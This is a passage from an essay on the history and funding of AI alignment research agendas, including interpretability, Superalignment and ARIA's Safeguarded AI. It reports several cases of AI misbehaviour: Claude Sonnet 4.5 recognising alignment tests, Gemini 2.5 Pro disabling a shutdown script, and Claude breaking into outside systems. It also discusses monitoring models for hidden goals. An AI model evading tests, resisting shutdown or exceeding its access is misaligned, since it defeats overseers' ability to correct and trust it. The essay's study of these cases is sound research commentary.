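Smith and colleagues also admitted that they were now less sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten a linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. It may depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, although that would make the linear probe's strong performance on unfamiliar prompts surprising. An SAE could also have a feature for every irrelevant clue, in which case using only a few features would not stop a probe from relying on irrelevant clues.

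Their main answer was that the explanation didn't matter much for the decision. They wanted to detect things like harmful intent, and SAEs had not helped. One failure could be due to a badly chosen task, but if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find important tasks where they beat simple methods. The burden of proof was on SAEs because they took more resources. This seems right as a reason to spend less on SAEs, but it is weaker evidence that they can't discover things, which the test hardly examined.

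A 2025 result also weakened the older evidence. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, get about the same results on many of the usual measures as SAEs trained on a trained model. One possible reason is that ordinary text already consists of many ingredients that each appear rarely, and a random network largely preserves this structure. An SAE can then find a feature that neatly matches a word without showing anything about how the model works. Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model has learned, but average scores can't identify them. Comparison with a random network is a simple control that would have been very useful before companies trained SAEs with millions of features.

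### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems more directly relevant to making AGI safe. Nanda had told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help with safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. It then chooses a proxy task that researchers can attempt on current models. They try the simplest methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning. They can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

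The DeepMind team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. To make the model less aware of being tested, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took two contrasting prompts, found the difference between the activations they produced, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although a year earlier DeepMind's researchers would have expected SAEs to help. They noted that the subtraction could have caused the misbehaviour by changing something else in the model, but they doubted it.

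In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers explained this behaviour without looking inside the model. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Google DeepMind gave two main reasons for changing direction. First, recent models do things that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers can now study behaviour they previously had to imagine. Second, progress towards fully reverse-engineering models had been disappointing. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs would work, because it had mostly measured how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number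 of features, and nobody could say how accurate they needed to be. The team thanked Shlegeris and Greenblatt, among others, for making many of these points earlier.

A critic replied in the comments that this way of thinking leads people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, or chosen their work by asking what would be useful within ten years. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. It argued only that the field already had too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. That claim is modest, but the team also admitted that it was hard to tell how many people were really attempting full reverse-engineering.

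*the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different complaint, that people can't pursue both understanding and good task scores because the scores soon take priority. It cites tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. This is a real danger with those tools, but a poor objection to proxy tasks in general, because some of them test understanding directly. In one that DeepMind's team admired, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it.

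### The defence of full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao defended the ambitious version of the research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared studying behaviour to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thought that AGI would probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

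DeepMind's team had said that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Gao disagreed, because researchers can measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, using causal scrubbing or a similar method. Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao knew of, so researchers were using weaker measures and could move to stricter ones as their methods improved. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody could recognise success, although the zero scores also show that success is far away.

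The best evidence of progress was OpenAI's work on models with very few connections. In 2022 researchers had explained a simple language-model behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and their explanation left out a large part of the model. OpenAI could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it did so by training small new models to be easy to understand. Gao guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models, and hoped that an interpretable version of GPT-1, from 2018, would teach them how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

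One reader argued that no one could fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. If Gao settled for explanations that were merely more reliable than the alternatives, the reader saw little difference between his approach and pragmatic interpretability. Another reader gave what may be a better defence, arguing that developers who use a simple detector to decide which models to keep will tend to select models whose bad behaviour it misses. People who understood the cause of that behaviour could correct it directly, and they might be harder to fool.

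### Who kept using SAEs

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools, on December 22, 2025, three weeks after explaining why it had moved away from SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website where people can look through a model's features, highlighted the collection the following month. The release was consistent with the team's explanation, because the team still thought SAEs were good for finding unexpected things inside a model. Outside researchers could use them for this without sharing the team's views on what the field should prioritize.

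Anthropic stayed with the larger programme for longer. Anthropic (2025) described finding the features and then tracing the circuits through which they affect one another. With this method it found, for example, that a model can plan ahead without writing the plan down. In its June *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool for studying behaviour that matters to safety, but complained that a short conversation can produce anything from thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern only grammar or particular words.

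Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before giving them to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In one test, a chatbot wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE mostly produced features for digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the new version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new features as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking a turn out from nine others, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because they leave out the exact words.

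Anthropic has now made a change similar to DeepMind's. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on fully understanding how networks work, but over the past year had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and developers who can't rely on reading a model's reasoning need some way to look inside it. The team also has to investigate real incidents, such as those in which Claude broke into outside computer systems. Lindsey's reasons concern the growing need for quick answers more than any particular failure of SAEs.

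### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they thought neurons were unreadable, and in 2026 several groups tested that belief. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, so researchers can trace circuits through neurons directly. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, was a co-author.

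Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, goes much further. Cammarata, who helped establish the case for superposition, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that had earlier trained its own SAEs. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car detector in Inception v1 fed into a group of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

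Cammarata also retrained Inception using other researchers' improvements for helping deep networks learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same network size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but they didn't start mixing unrelated things.

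Based on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in language models have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many neurons that seem mixed developed from a single meaning. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

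These percentages depend on how one counts, as Cammarata says. They mostly describe strong activations, and they change with what one accepts as a single job. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises them, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's follow-up paper, has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which a judge could use to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is easy because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and then substituted activations predicted from its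 description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Even if each neuron is readable, a person could still have far too many to read.

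Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, studied how neurons affect a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One neuron becomes active for both John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, although its activations alone would suggest that it represents unrelated concepts, like a neuron that responds to cats and cars. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

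This is good evidence against the practical conclusion people drew from superposition, that researchers must untangle a network before they can read it, but weaker evidence against superposition itself. A neuron that adds only one concept at a time could still add different concepts on different occasions. The number of concepts also depends on how one counts them, since "John" is one word but can refer to two men.

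The evidence also concerns only neurons. A language model passes information from layer to layer through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. This list usually has fewer numbers than a single layer has neurons, which makes packing features together more useful there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is correct, the founding assumption was wrong about the cat and car neuron but right about the residual stream, where DeepMind had trained the SAEs for its test.

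Neurons have one clear advantage over SAEs because they need no extra training, but they don't seem to solve the problem that led DeepMind to change course. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model.

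## When do employers and funders decide an agenda's fate?

Redwood and Google DeepMind cut back their interpretability work because their own researchers had lost confidence in it. Other agendas end while their researchers still believe in them, because an employer closes the team or a funder runs out of money. Outsiders learn less about the research from these closures, since a company can close a promising project for the same reasons as a hopeless one. The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which lasted about ten months of a planned four years.

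### An automated alignment researcher

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company had no way to control an AI much smarter than people, and human feedback would not be enough to align one. The team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use huge amounts of computing power to have it help align smarter systems.

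The plan had three parts:

1. **Train the automated researcher** on tasks that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems would help with the judging, and the team would study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can judge.
2. **Check the result** by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. **Test the checks** by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

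OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems by July 2027 and said that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety communities. Few research teams have set a deadline for their agenda or let outsiders decide whether it has succeeded.

The plan to automate alignment research makes the problem smaller, because people only have to align a system about as capable as themselves. But it only works if checking alignment research is easier for them than doing it. This is plausible for experiments, which other people can repeat, and more doubtful for conceptual work. Open Philanthropy's reviewers and MIRI never agreed on whether MIRI's papers mattered, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone. An automated researcher that was trying to mislead people would have many opportunities to do so.

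The team's main paper, from December 2023, dealt with the first part of the plan. People will one day have to supervise models smarter than they are, and the researchers imitated this by having a small model supervise a large one. A model about as capable as GPT-2 answered a set of questions, often wrongly, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on its answers. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 had closed:

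> gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is GPT-4's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's answers is right 81% of the time. It has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 70%. If it had copied the supervisor's answers exactly, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

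When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with a method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own full ability when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies align models. The researchers also warned that future models might be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's. The paper was a promising start on one part of the plan, but it was far from a way to supervise a superintelligence.

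### The promised computing power

OpenAI had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The team never received close to the computing power it was promised, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

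Five of these people said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

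Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. This is a respectable approach to research, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for something similar the following year. But DeepMind's researchers made that decision themselves and published the experiments behind it. Altman and Brockman gave their reasons after the leaders of OpenAI's team had left, and did not point to any result that counted against the plan.

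The evidence that Superalignment was short of chips is fairly good, since Leike described the shortage publicly and several anonymous sources agreed with him. It doesn't show that the plan would have worked with more chips. The project ended before anyone could find out, so its closure should hardly change anyone's opinion of automated alignment research.

### What remained at OpenAI

Some of the work continued after the team was disbanded. In June 2024 OpenAI published the study that applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4, along with a model that finds bugs in code written by other models. Members of the team had worked on both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he also estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on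 AGI safety were left by that August, and he thought those who had gone were "sort of individually giving up".

Leike now leads Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team. Google DeepMind has engineers working on automated alignment research. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that 2 to 20 full-time people across the field work on having weak models supervise strong ones.

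In late 2025 OpenAI had an alignment team and several others for interpretability, robustness and oversight, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists "no named successor to Superalignment". OpenAI's publications that year included work on why training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, and on reducing scheming by models. These topics are close to the second and third parts of the 2023 plan, but OpenAI no longer had the plan's deadline, its reserved computing power or its commitment to a single overall approach.

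OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then:

- By February 2026 it had disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported.
- In July it merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
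- In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among other groups. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Some of these changes affected teams whose main work was not alignment research, so it is misleading to present them all as one long retreat from it, as people often do. The mission alignment team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, and the Preparedness team judged how dangerous models were. The AGI readiness team, which OpenAI closed in October 2024, mostly worked on policy. Closing such teams may make OpenAI less safe, but it doesn't end a technical agenda.

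Brockman defended the latest changes as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", in a statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Integration lets safety researchers influence a model while colleagues are still building it, but it also leaves nobody whose main job is to defend a long-term project when chips are scarce. Superalignment struggled even with a co-founder in charge, and a project without a separate team would probably struggle more.

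### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

Conjecture, an AI company founded in London in 2022, tried to increase the number of agendas. Its incubator, Refine, looked for people who would develop their own radically different agendas, as Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy had. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argued that newcomers overestimated how much mathematics and machine learning they needed and had almost no way to get feedback unless they already knew researchers.

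Refine's first cohort had five participants and ended in autumn 2022. Two went on to pursue their own research bets, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, scored this as zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*.

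Shimi gave several reasons for the result. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were much alike and unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits that independent researchers need, such as the ability to generate ideas or tolerate the insecurity, but each had to improve on at least one. He also thought he should have started by teaching the existing research and attacking the participants' assumptions about alignment.

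He could have fixed these faults in a second cohort, but he had come to doubt the programme's goal. He argued that training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He had his own ideas about that and wanted to work on them. Other programmes were already training researchers, and he thought he was worse at it than most of the people running them.

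Few organisations publish a failure this plainly, especially when all participants said they would highly recommend the programme. But the score is weak evidence that incubators can't produce new agendas. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing one, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. Shimi also counted new agendas only a few weeks after the cohort ended, and one can take years to develop. His decision has stronger support, because it rested mainly on what else he could do with his time.

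### The collapse of FTX

Agendas can also lose their funding for reasons unrelated to research. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund with several colleagues. It quickly became one of the larger funders of work on AI risk. On November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

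Grantees who had already received their money risked losing it, because a court could reclaim it for FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant, since it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. It had other support and kept its agenda, but an independent researcher living on a grant had fewer options.

The collapse also affected people who had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply, paused most new commitments in this area for several weeks, and raised its standard for grants because more projects were competing for its money. A proposal that would have been funded in October could therefore be rejected in December. Nobody can say how many agendas ended this way, because people who never start work on an agenda don't publish updates about it.

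### Why ARIA changed Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. The programme, which began in 2024, aimed to make AI prove that its work was safe. For example:

1. An AI proposes a plan for balancing an electricity grid overnight. It also supplies a proof that, in a mathematical model of the grid, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit.
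2. A small program that people trust checks the proof.
3. The operators use the plan only if the proof is correct.

ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. The operators don't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the plan, but they need to trust the model of the grid, because the proof doesn't cover a storm that the model leaves out.

The programme had three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, others would demonstrate them in areas such as power grids and supply chains, and a non-profit would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use the tools. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals for the non-profit's work.

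In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon be able to do much of what the competition was meant to achieve. When he mentioned that he would probably select no team, a colleague asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

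ARIA later dropped a planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. The original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million would go to the mathematical tools. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient.

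ARIA's decision about the money seems right. A public agency shouldn't spend £18 million on abilities that companies are about to produce anyway, and MIRI wanted to work on problems that few others were working on for much the same reason. But ARIA played down how much it had changed when it said its conviction in the vision was "unchanged". It kept the method but replaced much of the argument for how the method would lead to safety. Dalrymple suggested a mathematically verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would help keep out hackers, including AI ones, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI without a gatekeeper.

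### Where the people and money are

Arb's survey gives the most detailed picture of how the field divides its effort, covering the year to November 2025. Its estimates for some of the agendas show how much the companies dominate:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Main funders |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models until outputs look right) | over 500 | most of the industry |
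| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | over 100 | most of the large AI companies |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 | AI companies, universities |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 | foundations, British and Canadian institutes, companies |
| Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training | 10–50 | Coefficient Giving |
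| How stories about AI affect AI | 1–10 | unclear |

Adding these figures would not give a reliable total, because the ranges are wide and the same person can appear under several agendas. The figures also cover different kinds of work. Much of iterative alignment is product development that companies would pay for even if nobody worried about catastrophe, so its 500 people have not necessarily been taken from other work. At each of the five large companies that Arb compared, safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff.

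The survey also counts 44 publications on sparse autoencoders and related methods, 10 on agent foundations, 6 on debate and 4 on tiling agents. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. It doesn't add up public funding, so it is less clear how money is divided than how people are.

Outside the companies, the most important funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Earlier that year it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, mostly for experiments on language models but also for some theory. It also paid for Arb's survey. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million fund that supports complexity theory and game theory, among other subjects, as well as experiments. ARIA's £59 million for one programme is larger than either sum, so a single director's change of mind can matter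 a great deal.

### Does concentration narrow the research?

Critics of this arrangement worry that a few employers and funders decide what everyone tries. The Superalignment case supports this worry, since a handful of managers could deprive a project of resources even though the company had called it its chief research bet. The collapse of FTX also supports it, because money became scarcer even for people FTX had never funded.

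Employers can also influence what researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but The Obsolete Newsletter quoted him as writing that "for me the constraints have become too much". Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI. If companies hold back unwelcome results, outsiders will misjudge which agendas are working.

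Altman has described the choice of topics differently, saying of his researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". This may be true of what they think about, but managers still decide who gets the chips. A researcher whose idea needs thousands of chips can't pursue it unless managers allocate them.

Defenders reply that much of this research would be impossible elsewhere. The Superalignment team could train GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers because it worked at the company that owned GPT-4. Anthropic had a new release to check and access to the model's activations, so it could discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. Companies also see how models fail in real use, which gives researchers feedback that MIRI never had. Outsiders can do a good deal with open models such as Gemma, but they can't study a leading closed model in the same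 way unless its owner gives them access.

Managers can also end an agenda at an independent organization. MIRI's leaders ended its agent foundations work when it had two years of reserves. Conjecture's Refine program suggests that the supply of people may be narrow too, since it set out to find unusual thinkers but still drew on the same few communities as everyone else.

Both sides are largely right, but about different agendas. Research on the newest models depends on the companies that build them, and the main danger is that a company will drop it or keep its results private. Theoretical work needs little more than salaries and time, so it could easily have many small funders, yet it often depends on one or two. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's model of how scientists divide their labour gives a reason to keep some people on the less popular approaches. Adding funders would help with this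 only if they judged proposals differently, since foundations that consult the same advisers would probably turn down the same people.

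## How did other sciences choose their first problems?

Funders and managers have to back alignment agendas before anyone knows which will work. Scientists in older fields faced the same uncertainty when they chose their first problems, and historians can now see how some of those choices turned out. Some scientists began with a striking effect that nobody could explain, others with the simplest organism they could find, and a few with a formal idealisation, as MIRI did in alignment.

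### The Leyden jar

Early in the eighteenth century, researchers could make electricity by rubbing glass, but they disagreed about which of its effects mattered. According to Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science*, one group thought attraction was fundamental, explained repulsion as a mechanical bounce, and put off studying conduction. Another took attraction and repulsion equally seriously but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Almost no early surveys of electrical effects mention that chaff flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, because the bounce looked mechanical rather than electrical.

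If electricity is a fluid, it might be possible to bottle it. In late 1745 Ewald von Kleist, in Pomerania, charged a bottle through a nail, touched the nail and got a nasty shock. He wrote to academics in Berlin, Halle, Leipzig and Gdańsk, but none of them could repeat the experiment, according to Chemistry World's *The shocking start to the electrical age*. Linda Hall Library's *Ewald Jürgen von Kleist* explains that he hadn't told them to hold the bottle in one hand while charging it, because he didn't know this mattered. A few months later, Pieter van Musschenbroek and his friends in Leiden found the same effect. Jean-Antoine Nollet read Musschenbroek's letter to the Paris Academy of Sciences in April 1746 and repeated the experiment, according to Linda Hall Library's *Pieter van Musschenbroek*.

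The hand was the puzzle. Researchers had learned to insulate anything they wanted to electrify, so that the electricity wouldn't escape, but this jar worked only when somebody standing on the floor held it. Benjamin Franklin explained it as follows:

1. The machine pushes extra fluid into the jar. The fluid can't pass through the glass.
2. The extra fluid repels the fluid on the outside of the glass, and an equal amount runs off through the person's hand into the ground. If nothing touches the outside, the fluid there can't leave, so very little can enter the jar.
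3. The inside now has too much fluid and the outside too little. Anyone who touches both gives the fluid a way back, and feels a shock.

Franklin tested this by hanging a cork between a wire from the inside of the jar and a wire from the outside. The cork swung back and forth, carrying electrical fluid across, until the jar was discharged.

Franklin's theory never fully explained why two bodies that both lack fluid repel each other. Most researchers accepted it anyway because it explained the Leyden jar, and nearly everything else, better than its rivals. Nollet continued to oppose it, and Franklin wrote that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two fluids. Researchers soon agreed that no experiment could distinguish the one-fluid theory from the two-fluid theory, and supporters of both kept working.

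Nobody had chosen the Leyden jar as a first problem. It came from people whose theory explained most of the known effects badly, which supports Kuhn's point that a narrow preconception can be productive. But the jar could end the argument about electricity because it was cheap to make, its effect was unmistakable, and people could repeat it whatever theory they held. The closest equivalent in alignment may be a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, since researchers with very different agendas now have to deal with that.

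### Delbrück and the virus he could count

The German physicist Max Delbrück wanted to know how living things copy themselves. In 1935 he helped interpret experiments that used radiation to cause mutations in flies, hoping to learn what genes were made of. That approach never revealed the chemistry of the gene. In 1937 he moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn fly genetics, but he couldn't follow the papers, in which "every genotype was about a mile long", as he recalled in a 1978 interview.

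Delbrück then met Emory Ellis, who had isolated a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. Ellis put phage on a plate covered with bacteria, and by the next morning each virus particle had made a clear hole about a millimetre wide. Researchers could therefore count the holes to count particles far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Delbrück was overwhelmed by how simple this was and asked to join Ellis. After a year Ellis had to stop because his fellowship was for cancer research. Delbrück continued, and at one point lived for several months on money borrowed from friends.

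In *A Physicist Looks at Biology* (1949), Delbrück called a suggestion by Niels Bohr "the prime motive" for at least one physicist's interest in biology, clearly meaning his own. Physicists had learned that an experiment to find exactly where an atom's electron is makes the atom's energy uncertain, so they need two descriptions that they can't apply at the same time. Bohr suggested that something similar might be true of life. Delbrück doubted that anyone could measure a single cell finely enough to calculate its behaviour from quantum mechanics. He thought some features of cells, perhaps including replication, might follow laws of their own that were only loosely related to physics. This explanation differs slightly from the common account that he was looking for new laws of physics.

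No such laws appeared. Cells copy their genes by ordinary chemistry, using each strand of DNA as a template for a new one. In his Nobel lecture, *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology* (1969), Delbrück said that molecular genetics had solved this riddle. He also published a memo he had written in August 1937, before he met Ellis, in which he guessed that replication was "a particular trick of organic chemistry".

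Delbrück leaned towards a chemical explanation of life in 1937 and towards Bohr's view in 1949, and worked on phage in between. He could do this because counting the holes phage made in a layer of bacteria was useful whichever view was right. Researchers rarely have this freedom when their field starts from a formalism.

### The 1943 experiment

When phage attacks a culture of bacteria, a few usually survive, and their descendants are resistant. Biologists disagreed about whether the virus caused the resistance or whether some bacteria had already mutated before it arrived. Testing the survivors' descendants couldn't settle this, because they would be resistant either way. Salvador Luria, who had begun working with Delbrück, tried measuring the proportion of resistant bacteria and got a different result every day. According to Genes to Genomes, he then watched a colleague hit the jackpot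 on a slot machine and realised that he could use the variation to find out which explanation was right.

Suppose one bacterium doubles ten times to make 1,024. A mutation in one of the two cells present after the first doubling produces 512 resistant cells by the end, while a mutation in one cell after the ninth doubling produces only two. So if mutations arise before the bacteria meet the virus, most cultures should have few resistant bacteria and an occasional culture should have very many. If the virus causes resistance, each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of resistant bacteria. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) should then be about equal to the mean.

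In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) grew 87 separate cultures, each from at most a few hundred bacteria to about 240 million. After they added the virus, 29 cultures had no resistant bacteria, 17 had one, and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture, and the variance was 6,431. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so their counting method hadn't caused the variation between cultures.

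The same data gave them the mutation rate. If the average culture has *m* mutations, and they happen independently, then:

> share of cultures with no mutations = e⁻ᵐ

A third of the cultures had none, so *m* was 1.1. Dividing *m* by the number of bacteria and adjusting for the time between divisions gave about three mutations per billion bacteria in each division cycle.

Luria and Delbrück were also lucky in their strain of bacteria. Many bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which can make them resistant after exposure to a virus, but this strain had no working version. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) write in *Historical Highlight* that a different strain would probably have given less clear results. Luria and Delbrück had warned that their result might not be a general rule.

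Delbrück and Luria also made it easier for others to build on their work. They set aside 25 years of earlier phage results and concentrated on seven strains, according to Caltech. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded most of the main researchers to use the same strains, and newcomers learned the methods at a summer course.

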